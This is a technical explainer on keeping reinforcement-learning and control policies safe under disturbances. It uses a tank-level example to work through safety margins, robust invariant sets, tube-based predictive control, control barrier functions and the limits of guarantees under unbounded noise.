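# Keeping a Reinforcement-Learning Policy Safe Under Disturbances With a Conservative Baseline

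## What does it mean for a policy to stay safe under disturbances?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the program observes the state of a system (for a drone, its position and speed), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns each observation into an action, and the program learns by adjusting this rule until the total reward is high. Control engineers have long designed such rules by hand and call them controllers; the word "policy" covers both. Safety is a separate requirement that the state stay inside a safe set, such as the positions in which the drone touches no wall.

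Whether a policy meets that demand depends on the system it acts on, which designers rarely know exactly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review meant to give control theory and reinforcement learning a common vocabulary, writes the dynamics as x_next = f(x, u, w), where x is the state, u the action and w the noise at that step. It splits f into a nominal model, which holds what the designer knew beforehand, and an unknown part. A disturbance is any influence on the system other than the policy's actions, such as wind, a noisy sensor, a motor that delivers less thrust than commanded, or an error in the model.

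A tank of liquid is enough to show most of the difficulty. Its level x must stay at or below 1. At each step the policy adds or drains an amount u and a disturbance w does the same, so x_next = x + u + w. This is the plainest case of the system x_next = ax + bu + w that Schiffer and Janson (2025) study in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, where their everyday example is the temperature of a room. Suppose the policy aims at a set-point r and closes a fixed fraction 1 − ρ of the gap at each step, with ρ between 0 and 1. Then u = (1 − ρ)(r − x), and the level moves by

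x_next = r + ρ(x − r) + w.

With ρ = 0 the policy corrects a deviation in one step; with ρ = 0.9 it removes a tenth of it.

Suppose too that a fuller tank is worth more, so the operator wants a high r. In the nominal model, where w = 0, the set-point r = 1 is safe because a level that starts below 1 rises towards 1 and never passes it. But if the level is at 1, any upward disturbance, however small, breaks the constraint at the next step. The distance 1 − r is the policy's margin at the set-point, and its conservatism is the value lost by running the tank lower than the nominal model would allow.

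### Where disturbances enter, and when

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks built around disturbances to the policy's observations, its actions, and the environment that responds. The tank has all three kinds of disturbance, and they behave differently.

Process noise is w itself, liquid that sloshes in or out. Sensor noise is an error v in the gauge, which makes the policy correct the wrong level and adds −(1 − ρ)v to the next level. This term is almost as large as the gauge error when the policy corrects hard, with ρ near 0, and shrinks as the policy becomes more sluggish. So the ρ that copes best with sloshing is not the one that copes best with a bad gauge. Actuator error means that the pump delivers, say, 1.1u when the policy commands u. This error is zero when the policy commands nothing and largest when the correction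 is largest.

Modelling error can take any of these forms. If the true tank follows x_next = 1.02x + u + w, the 0.02x missing from the model acts as a disturbance whose size depends on the state. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) treats modelling error this way, as an unknown function d(x) with a bound that may differ from state to state. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) train a policy for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) on a model that contains only position and velocity and lets the policy set the tilt at will. In the full system, the tilt lags behind the command, so they point out that a policy that never leaves the safe set in the simplified model can leave it in the full one.

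Real machines face several of these at once. *Fuz-RL* (2026) perturbs observations, actions and physical parameters such as a quadrotor's mass, first separately and then together, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the separate effects. Gu and colleagues found that current algorithms often fell short on challenging tasks even with a disturbance at only one place.

When a disturbance acts matters as much as where it enters. Many proofs assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed across steps, as *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) does. Independent pushes partly cancel, but a vehicle that lingers in one part of a wind field feels much the same push step after step. *BRACE* (2026) deals with navigation under bounded disturbances that vary over space, such as wind fields. In the tank, the deviation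 builds up under a steady push, because the policy removes only a fraction 1 − ρ of it before the next push arrives. Some disturbances last for a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and the benchmark of Gu and colleagues can either hold a disturbance that long or redraw it at every step.

Other disturbances respond to what the policy does. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes training against an adversary that chooses its action based on the same observation the agent receives. Such an adversary can wait to push until the tank is nearly full, whereas independent noise would coincide with that moment only by chance. Disturbances can also respond to the policy without being hostile, as when other drivers react to a car.

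### What the designer knows about the disturbance

The weakest assumption about how disturbances behave over time is that |w| never exceeds some bound. This assumption also often reduces performance the most. Robust control, the branch of control theory that designs for the worst case, uses bounds of this kind. A policy that is safe for every sequence of disturbances within the bound is safe whether they are independent, persistent or adversarial. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), a case study on drone flight, treats a maximum disturbance fixed in advance as a conservative worst-case assumption, and instead refines its disturbance model during training. In the 2017 framework, a tighter bound enlarges the set of states that count as safe and leaves more freedom to learn, but the bound must still be wide enough to contain the true dynamics, or the guarantee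 no longer applies.

A designer who knows the distribution of the disturbance can do better than plan for the worst case. In *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) assume a normal distribution and keep the state within its limits with a probability chosen beforehand. Schiffer and Janson also assume a known noise distribution, but their learner does not know a and b.

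Often the designer knows only the disturbance's mean and variance, which don't determine how large it can be or how often large values occur. For example, a tank disturbance with mean 0 and variance 0.01 could be uniform between about −0.17 and 0.17. It could also be normal with standard deviation 0.1, in which case it has no largest value. Or it could be zero 99% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance, so that an upward disturbance large enough to overfill a half-full tank occurs once every 200 steps on average.

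In the last case, the designer has only samples, such as a log of past gusts. The designer can use them to estimate everything above. The error depends on the number of samples and on whether future weather resembles the weather in the log, since a log from calm days contains no direct evidence about storms.

### Three requirements that all go by the name of safety

The strictest requirement is a hard constraint, which the policy must never violate under any disturbance in the allowed class. It involves no probabilities. For the tank, it means x ≤ 1 at every step, for every sequence of w within the bound. Brunke and colleagues place hard constraints at the top of their three levels of safety. No policy can meet this requirement forever under normally distributed noise added at each step, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs.

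The probabilistic requirement is that the whole run, for a chosen number of steps T, stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Rabiei and colleagues use this definition, with a finite T for the reason just given. It is stricter than requiring the same probability at each step, which is how Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic level. If violations are independent, a policy that is safe at each step with probability 0.99 has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one. Averages over time raise a similar problem. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the whole-run requirement with one on the probability of being safe averaged over the steps, and notes that this condition is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A policy can average 99% by being unsafe throughout one run in a hundred,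 or by breaking the constraint once in every run of a hundred steps.

The third requirement limits an expected cost. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a safety cost c(x, u) for each step, and the policy must solve

maximise E[sum of rewards] subject to E[sum of costs] ≤ d.

This is a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy's slack is the limit d minus its expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint and explain that this one is among the most popular because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. An algorithm can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward, adjust the weight λ as it learns, and otherwise run ordinary reinforcement learning.

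An expected cost looks much weaker than a probability for the whole run, but a suitable choice of cost connects the two. Let c = 1 at every step spent outside the safe set and 0 elsewhere, without discounting (that is, later steps count as much as early ones). The sum of costs is then N, the number of violations in the run. The union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities, gives

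P(at least one violation) ≤ P(violation at step 1) + … + P(violation at step T) = E[N].

If E[N] ≤ δ, the run is free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument does not require independence, so it also works for persistent wind. Wachi and colleagues prove the inequality in their survey, and Rabiei and colleagues train their quadrotor policy on this constraint, with d = δ.

The counting requirement implies the probabilistic one, but not the reverse. For example, a policy that leaves the safe set in 1% of runs, and stays out for 50 steps each time, meets the probabilistic requirement with δ = 0.01. But its expected number of violations is 0.5, fifty times what the counting requirement permits, so training on the count would reject it. The two requirements are equivalent when a run stops at its first violation, because the number of violations N is then either 0 or 1.

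Discounting weakens the link between a limit on cumulative cost and the probability of a violation. Reinforcement-learning algorithms commonly multiply the cost at step t by γ to the power t, with γ slightly below 1, so late violations hardly count. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect when the limit allots δ/(T + 1) to each step. With γ = 0.99, their formula allows a violation probability of about 1.7δ for T = 100 and about 30δ for T = 500. Their humanoid robot makes 50 decisions a second, so it reaches 500 steps in ten seconds. A tighter limit restores the guarantee but makes the policy more conservative. The researchers still trained on a cumulative cost because using the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly due to its sparse signal.

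The connection disappears with other costs and other limits. Suppose the cost is the number of litres the tank spills in a day, with a limit of 1 on average. One policy spills a litre every day, and another spills 1,000 litres on one day in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so the constraint does not distinguish between them. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, object to average safety for this reason and cite Mars rovers, for which a single violation may end the mission.

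However, limiting the number of violations doesn't limit their severity. If the large spill happens in one step, the second policy has an expected count of 0.001 violations a day and meets a limit of δ = 0.01, while the policy that spills a litre every day does not. A limit of, say, 25 violations per run also puts no bound on the probability of a run with none.

### What the baseline policy is for

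These requirements don't specify *when* safety has to hold. Many algorithms in the survey of constraint formulations are designed to produce a safe policy by the end of training but allow violations before then. Violations during training are often unacceptable on a real machine, which is the reason for using a baseline policy that the machine's operators already trust to be safe. For the tank, the baseline might be the same rule with r = 0.5.

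A baseline can serve as the starting policy, which learning then changes in small steps. Mestres and colleagues show that if their algorithm starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the constraint violation stays below a certain level throughout training. That level is set by the bias in the algorithm's estimates and the number of trial runs per update. If the starting policy is unsafe, the violation only decays towards that level.

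A conservative baseline can also serve as a fallback, which takes over when the learned policy's action looks dangerous. For this purpose, the method of Okawa and colleagues uses conservative inputs that contain no exploration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions replacing highly uncertain learned policies with "more stable baseline policies". The simplest fallback is an emergency stop, and the 2023 paper on safe exploration by Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues relies on one. It assumes that the stop works from every state and returns the system to a safe initial state, which may be reasonable for an arm bolted to a laboratory bench but not for a drone in flight.

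The baseline's third use is to provide real data. Running it produces a record of how the real system behaves, including its response to disturbances, and a program can learn from that record without operating the machine. The survey of constraint formulations recommends learning from previously collected data because the training itself poses no risk.

A policy can be good at one of these jobs and poor at another. A fallback has to recover from states it would never have entered by itself. A tank held near 0.5 is safe, but its log contains few readings near 1, where a less conservative candidate policy would operate.

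"Baseline" also has an unrelated meaning in the theoretical literature. Regret is the extra cost a learning algorithm incurs compared with some reference policy, and papers on regret call that reference the baseline. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in the first part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, list "regret baseline" as a column in their table of results. They compare against the best policy in a broader class, whereas earlier work compared against the best safe linear controller. In the 2025 sequel, that class consists of linear rules with a correction wherever the predicted next state would leave its limits, and the best of them is chosen with full knowledge of the dynamics that the learner still has to discover. A "stronger" baseline in this sense performs better and is harder to match. It need not be more cautious than the constraint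 requires, and nobody has to run it on the machine.

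## How much margin does a nominally safe policy need against bounded disturbances?

With its set-point at r = 1, the tank is safe only if there is no noise. If the level starts at the set-point, the deviation e = x − r, which follows e_next = ρe + w, is a weighted sum of past disturbances. When these are independent, continuous and symmetric around zero, the sum is positive with probability one half, so the tank is over its limit about half the time. Shrinking the noise a thousandfold makes the violations shallower but no less frequent. With ρ = 0, a run of ten steps stays within the limit about once in a thousand attempts. With ρ = 0.9, the violations cluster, so more runs have none, but the expected number per run is the same.

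### Why the best policy ends up at the edge

An engineer who knows about the noise would not choose r = 1, but a program that maximises reward in the nominal model will, because a fuller tank earns more reward. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for constrained Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. If every policy that maximises reward while ignoring the constraint exceeds the cost limit, then every policy that is optimal under the constraint has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

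The proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 10, one policy has an expected cost of 6, and another earns more reward at an expected cost of 26. Choosing the second policy with probability 0.2 at the start of each run, and the first otherwise, gives an expected cost of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26 = 10. This mixture meets the limit and earns more expected reward than the first policy alone, so the first policy isn't optimal. Fan and colleagues mix the policies' occupancy measures, which record the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state and action. This gives a single ordinary policy with the same expected reward and cost as the random choice.

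The theorem is about slack in expected cost, not a policy's distance from the edge of the safe set. In the nominal tank, every level up to 1 has zero cost, but the reward keeps rising up to the edge, so the margin disappears.

Learning algorithms don't always reach the optimum, and Fan and colleagues observe that standard gradient methods often stop with the cost still below its limit. Their own algorithm adds a correction that raises the cost when it is below the limit and lowers it when it is above. On a simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and stayed closer to the limit. They show that using up the slack can increase reward when the changes that improve reward also raise cost. This is a gain if the training model is right, but if the real system has disturbances that the model lacks, the slack would have absorbed some of the extra cost.

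*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) starts from nearly the same result and treats it as a weakness. Any policy that earns more than the constrained optimum must exceed the cost limit, since otherwise it would itself be the optimum. An adversary who corrupts an optimal policy's observations can therefore ignore the cost and look for errors that raise the reward. In the tank, a gauge that reads low makes the policy pump in more liquid. The contents become more valuable as the tank overfills, so an operator who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong.

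They also bound the extra cost in terms of Lε, where ε is the largest observation error and L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with the observation. However, the bound is loose over long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, no policy can accumulate a discounted cost above 100. The bound permits about 2 units of extra cost for Lε = 0.0001, but almost 1,000 for Lε = 0.01, which is no restriction. It supports preferring smooth policies and accurate sensors more than it supports any particular margin.

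### Predictive controllers with zero robustness

A controller can be fragile even when it operates well inside the constraints. At every step, model predictive control uses the nominal model to find the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective while meeting the constraints. It applies the first action, then measures the state and plans again. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, constructed nonlinear systems in which this procedure reaches its set-point in the nominal model, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state far from the set-point permanently. This happens even though the state never leaves the region where the controller can find a plan. The journal version is Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004), *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*.

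These examples lose stability, meaning that the state no longer settles at the set-point. This can happen only if the feedback law is discontinuous somewhere inside the region, so that two almost identical states get quite different actions. A tiny push can then replace one action with the other. Grimm and colleagues add that the problem doesn't arise for linear systems with convex constraints. The tank is such a system, and its level stays near r under small noise. But at r = 1 it still breaks the constraint half the time, so even a robustly stable policy needs a margin.

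A controller can tolerate small disturbances even when the cost of its best plan is discontinuous in the state. Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, prove this for a system in which one state variable changes by u and the other by u³. The cost jumps along a curve through the state space, but the controller's first move takes the state into a region away from that curve. The region and the curve meet only at the target, where the jump shrinks to zero.

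Noise can also make a controller designed for safety break its constraints. Esmaeili, Niknejad and Modares (2025), in *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems*, simulated a two-dimensional linear system under 100 random sequences of normally distributed noise. A safe controller whose design ignores the variance of the noise frequently broke the constraints, while their own controller, designed to keep the variance of violations small, satisfied them. They report this comparison in plots, without counts. The first controller also relies on a single ellipsoid of safe states and the second on a larger set built from several, so the treatment of variance may not explain the whole difference.

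In a further test, a controller optimised for performance alone stayed within the constraints in 0 of 100 runs, at an expected cost of 136,270. Blending it with the variance-aware safe controller made all 100 runs safe and raised the cost by about 0.2%, to 136,520. The safe controller alone cost 0.8% more than the optimal one. However, 100 safe runs are weaker evidence than they look, because a policy that fails in 3% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of achieving the same result.

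### The margin the tank needs

Suppose now that |w| never exceeds W. If the tank starts at its set-point, the deviation after t steps is at most

W(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(t−1)) = W(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ),

which is always below W/(1 − ρ). Setting r = 1 − W/(1 − ρ) therefore keeps the level at or below 1 forever. The same holds for any start within W/(1 − ρ) of the set-point, because a deviation of that size becomes at most ρW/(1 − ρ) + W, which is W/(1 − ρ) again. No smaller margin works for all time, since a steady push of W brings the deviation as close to W/(1 − ρ) as one likes.

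For W = 0.1 the margins are:

| Share of a deviation left after one correction (ρ) | Margin for 10 steps | Margin for any number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

For disturbances of the same size, the operator can run the tank at 0.8 when ρ = 0.5, but the set-point has to be 0, an empty tank, when ρ = 0.9. A low set-point alone therefore does not make a baseline policy robust. The baseline with r = 0.5 tolerates disturbances up to 0.25 if it closes half of each gap, but only 0.05 if it closes a tenth.

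Measurement and modelling errors also increase the required margin. If the gauge can be wrong by up to V in either direction, the margin becomes W/(1 − ρ) + V, because a gauge that always reads V too low raises the level by V whatever the value of ρ. If the true tank follows x_next = 1.02x + u + w, the term missing from the model is at most 0.02 as long as the tank is within its limit. The total disturbance is then at most 0.12, so the margin at ρ = 0.5 grows from 0.20 to 0.24.

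### When no policy is enough

All of this assumes the pump can deliver the correction the policy commands. Suppose the pump can change the level by at most U per step. If U is smaller than W, a steady upward push of W raises the level by at least W − U at every step, even with the pump draining at full power. A margin then only delays the violation. With U = 0.08 and W = 0.1, a tank that starts at 0.5 reaches its limit within 25 steps under any policy.

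A safe policy exists if the pump capacity U is at least W. The largest deviation is W/(1 − ρ), and the linear policy's largest correction is (1 − ρ) times that, or W. So the capacity needed to stay safe is W for every ρ, although recovering quickly from a start far outside the usual range can take more. A worn pump that delivers 90% of its rated flow needs a rating of W/0.9.

Every real system can face a disturbance too large for its actuators to counteract. Rawlings (2025), in his lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives the example of the tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear reactor, and requires only that feedback control tolerate small disturbances. Choosing a bound W therefore also means deciding which events the design won't cover.

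### Robust invariant sets

In the tank, a correction acts immediately, so the margin is a single number. Most machines have inertia, so their margin depends on the state. For example, a drone that flies towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² needs 0.5 m to stop in still air. If a tailwind can accelerate it forward at 2 m/s², only 2 m/s² of braking remains and it needs 1 m. At 0.7 m from the wall, the drone hasn't touched anything and its state is in the safe set, but no policy can prevent a collision in the worst wind.

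A robust invariant set leaves such states out. It is a subset of the safe set in which every state has an action that keeps the next state inside the subset for every disturbance within the bound. To find the largest such set, designers start with the whole safe set and remove every state from which no action guarantees a next state in the set. Removing states can make others fail the same test, so designers repeat it until there is nothing left to remove. For the tank with U = 0.08 and W = 0.1, each round cuts 0.02 off the top until no level is left. With U = 0.1, the first round removes nothing.

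Rawlings calls a set robustly positively invariant under a fixed policy if the state never leaves it when disturbances stay below some positive bound. For the tank under its linear policy, the levels within W/(1 − ρ) of r form such a set. Its size depends on ρ, whereas the largest robust invariant set depends only on what the pump can do.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest set by treating the policy and the disturbance as opponents in a game. Let l(x) be the distance from x to the edge of the safe set, negative outside it. The value V(x) is the smallest l the system will ever reach from x if the policy does its best and the disturbance its worst. It satisfies

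V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) },

and the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set. In continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type. The method handles nonlinear dynamics and also yields the best emergency action in every state. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* uses it to compute the region in which a learning policy may act freely.

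The method needs the dynamics, the limits on the actions and a bound on the disturbance, and its standard implementation stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, three state variables require a million values and six require a trillion. A quadrotor's full state has twelve variables, covering position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, and would require 10^24. Designers of larger systems therefore use a smaller invariant set of a convenient shape, such as an ellipsoid or a polyhedron. Every state in the smaller set is still safe, but the policy can't use the safe states outside it. Esmaeili and colleagues combined several ellipsoids because a single linear controller could make only part of their permitted region invariant.

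### Constraint tightening and tubes

Predictive controllers can avoid computing the largest set by building the margin into the plan. They plan with the nominal model but use stricter limits than the real ones, so that the true state stays within the real limits under any disturbance within the assumed bound. How strict the planning limits must be depends on the assumptions about later corrections used in the prediction.

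If the planner treats its actions as a fixed list, the disturbances in the tank add up. With W = 0.1, the predicted level must stay below 0.9 one step ahead, 0.8 two steps ahead and 0 ten steps ahead, so an eleven-step plan is impossible. In practice the controller will measure the level and correct it long before then, but the calculation ignores those corrections. This is an extreme case of a difficulty that *Robustness and Robust Design of MPC for Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* describes, in which enforcing the constraints for every admissible disturbance leads to very conservative solutions or to problems with no solution.

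Tube methods include later corrections in the prediction. They apply the planned action plus a feedback term that pulls the true state x back towards the planned state z. The tube is the band around the planned path that contains every path the disturbance can produce. In the tank, if the feedback term is −(1 − ρ)(x − z), the difference e = x − z follows the rule e_next = ρe + w. For ρ = 0.5, the limits on the planned level are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 for the first three steps, and they never fall below 0.8. The feedback term may need up to W of the pump's capacity U, so the plan can use only U − W.

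For a linear system, designers can calculate the tube in advance, and the problem at each step is about as large as in the nominal case. They need a nominal model, a bound on the disturbance and a feedback rule that works. Nonlinear systems are harder because the width of the tube depends on the path. In *A successive convexification approach for robust receding horizon control*, Lishkova and Cannon construct tubes that cover both the disturbances and the errors from approximating the nonlinear dynamics. They compute the plan by solving a sequence of convex optimisation problems, which solvers handle reliably.

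The most flexible approach is to plan a separate reaction to every possible disturbance, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a disturbance has three components and each can take two extreme values, there are 8 combinations at each step and 8^10, about a billion, over ten steps.

A more detailed description of the disturbance can also reduce the tightening. *Robust Receding-Horizon Control of Nonlinear Systems with State Dependent Uncertainties* (Pin, Magni and colleagues) allows the bound to vary with the state. A model that is accurate at low speed but poor at high speed then needs a wide margin only on the fast parts of the path, whereas with a single bound the margin would have to cover the largest error everywhere.

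### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function restricts each action as the policy takes it, without planning ahead. It is a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set and may shrink by at most a fixed proportion per step: h(x_next) ≥ αh(x), where α lies between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to discrete-time systems and requires it to hold with a chosen probability. Under bounded disturbances, the designer can instead require it to hold for every disturbance w within the bound.

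For the tank, let h = 1 − x, the room left at the top. In the worst case the next level is x + u + W, so the requirement becomes

u ≤ (1 − α)(1 − x) − W.

With α = 0.5 and W = 0.1, a policy may add up to 0.15 when the tank is half full, must stop filling at 0.8, and must drain at least 0.1 when the tank is full. The last condition is the same limit on control authority as before. A greedy policy that always adds as much as the rule permits is the linear policy with ρ = α and r = 1 − W/(1 − α). The barrier therefore requires the same margin as before, 0.2 here, but below that level the policy can take any action the rule permits.

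The check takes little computation because it covers only the next step. Finding the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose is also easy if the permitted actions form a convex set, but Mestres, Werner and colleagues point out that in discrete time the set is often not convex.

The harder task is finding h. Every safe state must have at least one permitted action, and an obvious choice of h can violate this requirement. For the drone, distance to the wall is a poor barrier function because at high speed the distance will shrink too fast whatever the drone does. Distance minus the worst-case stopping distance works better, but someone has to derive it. Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, automates the search for systems with polynomial dynamics and random noise, using recorded trajectories in place of a known model. For three systems with three state variables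 each, a laptop solved the design conditions in under two seconds. These conditions grow quickly with dimension, though. A polynomial of degree four has up to 35 terms in three variables and 1,820 in twelve.

### Letting the safe set grow with the disturbance

These methods all need W at the design stage. Input-to-state safety does not, but it guarantees only that the state stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set, with the excess shrinking to zero as the disturbance does. Suppose the tank's designer ignores w and requires h(x_next) ≥ αh(x) only in the nominal model. A disturbance can then reduce h by a further W at each step, so from any safe start h stays above −W/(1 − α). With α = 0.5 and W = 0.1, the level stays below 1.2.

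The overshoot is as large as the margin that a robust design would have kept. This overshoot is acceptable if the rim of the tank is at 1.2 and the limit of 1 was chosen to leave a reserve. If the liquid spills at 1, the designer has to lower the limit by 0.2, which gives the robust design again. The advantage of the nominal design is that the controller stays the same when the estimate of W changes, and only the overshoot needs recalculating. The designer still needs a valid barrier function for the nominal model and enough control authority.

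The idea is modelled on input-to-state stability, which Rawlings defines by a bound with two parts. The first depends on the starting point and decays with time, and the second depends on the largest disturbance so far. In the tank, these are ρ^t times the initial deviation and W/(1 − ρ). The controllers of Grimm and colleagues have no such bound whose second part vanishes with the disturbance, because a tiny disturbance can keep the state far from its target. The tank at r = 1 does better by this standard because, although it exceeds its limit half the time, the excess shrinks in proportion to the noise.

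### Do worst-case bounds waste performance?

Mestres, Werner and colleagues object that disturbance bounds are rarely known in practice and that designs based on them are overly conservative. For example, if the pushes on the tank at ρ = 0.9 are independent and spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the deviation has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the worst-case margin of 1.0 is more than seven standard deviations. The operator empties the tank to guard against a long series of maximum pushes in the same direction, which independent noise would almost never produce.

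In an example from Lavaei, a worst-case method found no safe controller for a spacecraft model with disturbances between −0.15 and 0.15 in each of three components. He then assumed that the disturbances were uniformly distributed over the same range, and his probabilistic method found a controller that is safe for 20 steps with probability at least 93%, at a confidence level of 96%. The worst-case calculation uses the square of the bound, 0.0225, while the probabilistic one uses the variance, 0.0075, plus an allowance of 0.01 for estimating it from data, which totals 0.0175. This reduction of about 22% was enough to make the problem solvable.

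In this example, a particular worst-case method fails where a probabilistic one succeeds. A robust controller may still exist, because both methods can find only proofs of a restricted form, and a system can be safe without such a proof. The guarantee of 93% over 20 steps is also modest. Over ten successive independent runs, it ensures only about a 48% chance of no violation, although the true chance may be much higher. Lavaei acknowledges that robust analysis, where it succeeds, has the advantage of adding no risk.

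Much of the seemingly wasted margin in the tank example comes from the slow policy. The bound of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.1 at ρ = 0 and 1.0 at ρ = 0.9, so a designer who finds the margin too large should try a faster correction before giving up the bound. Part of the remaining excess protects against persistent disturbances such as a steady wind, for which a margin calculated for independent noise would be too small. If the policy can estimate the steady part at run time and cancel it, the bound has to cover only the remainder. Cancelling 0.08 of the disturbance reduces the margin at ρ = 0.9 from 1.0 to 0.2.

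Slightly underestimating the disturbance need not be disastrous either. If the designer assumed W = 0.1 and the real disturbance reaches 0.15, a single such push takes the tank with ρ = 0.5 at most 0.05 over its limit, and a sustained one at most 0.1. These figures hold only if the pump is strong enough. If it can lower the level by at most 0.1 per step, a sustained push of 0.15 raises the level by at least 0.05 every step, and the tank eventually overflows whatever the set-point.

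## What can be guaranteed when the noise is unbounded or its distribution unknown?

The margin W/(1 − ρ) is infinite when the disturbance is unbounded. Normally distributed (Gaussian) noise is unbounded, and engineers often assume it because a sum of many small independent influences is roughly normal. Suppose the disturbance on the tank is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, independent from step to step. The operator must then decide how long the tank has to stay safe and how much risk of failure is acceptable before choosing a margin.

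### Why Gaussian noise rules out permanent safety

In a minimal example from *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024), the next state is u + w, where w is normal with standard deviation 1, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. Even with the best action, which is always u = 0, the state leaves this range with a probability of more than 30% at every step, so the chance of surviving ten steps is about 2%.

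Suppose that from every safe state, whatever the policy does, the next state is unsafe with probability at least p > 0. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at most (1 − p)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. A better policy can lower the risk at each step but can't eliminate it. As a result, a system that runs forever under unbounded noise leaves a bounded set with probability 1, as Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) state in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*.

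Eventual failure may take a very long time to happen. An empty tank overflows in one step only if the push exceeds 1, which is 20 standard deviations and has a probability below 10^−88. The argument rules out a guarantee with no time limit, but it doesn't show that failure is likely within the life of the machine. The normal distribution is also not a believable model of sloshing liquid at 20 standard deviations.

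### Exceptions

The argument works only if the safe set is bounded. If the operator could lower the level without limit, the margin could grow over time so that the probability of a violation at step t is 0.005/t². These probabilities add up to less than 1% over all time, and the margin would grow slowly, reaching only about 0.45 by the millionth step.

It also fails if the noise cannot push the system out of some part of the safe set, such as when a drone is on the ground with its motors off. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, the probability of staying safe forever is the probability of reaching such a region without a violation, or zero if no such region exists. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) expresses the same idea by requiring an "attractor" inside the set.

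In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove that, under bounded noise, some starting state has a positive chance of permanent safety if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set. They assume that the safe set is closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, and the disturbances are independent and can fall near any value in a known bounded range.

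For example, the tank with ρ = 0.5 and disturbances spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 needs a margin of 0.20 to be safe forever. If the operator keeps only 0.15, four successive pushes above 0.09 overfill the tank from any level it can reach. The chance of four such pushes in a row is 0.05^4, or about 6 in a million, but they eventually occur and the tank overflows, although no single push could cause this alone.

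Wu and colleagues build a test on this theorem. They first compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the known range of the disturbance. They then use samples to bound the probability that the system reaches this set within a fixed time without a violation on the way. This gives a permanent guarantee from finite data, at a stated confidence level. The guarantee is permanent only because the disturbance's range is known, and more samples cannot make up for not knowing it.

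Small errors in the model also matter more over an infinite run. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on the error in one step's probabilities doesn't in general extend to an infinite horizon. If the modeled system never leaves a certain region, but the real system leaves it with probability one in a billion per step and then fails, the chance of permanent safety falls from 1 to 0. Over 1,000 steps, the same error lowers the chance of staying safe by at most one in a million.

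In continuous time, noise that fades near the boundary can make permanent safety possible, but only under strict conditions. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes a 2021 theorem that several later papers had used. According to the theorem, a system stays safe with probability 1 if its barrier function h never falls, on average, faster than at the rate h. A particle in Brownian motion, moving at random without drift, meets this condition for h(x) = x because its average rate of change is zero, but it still crosses zero and leaves the safe set.

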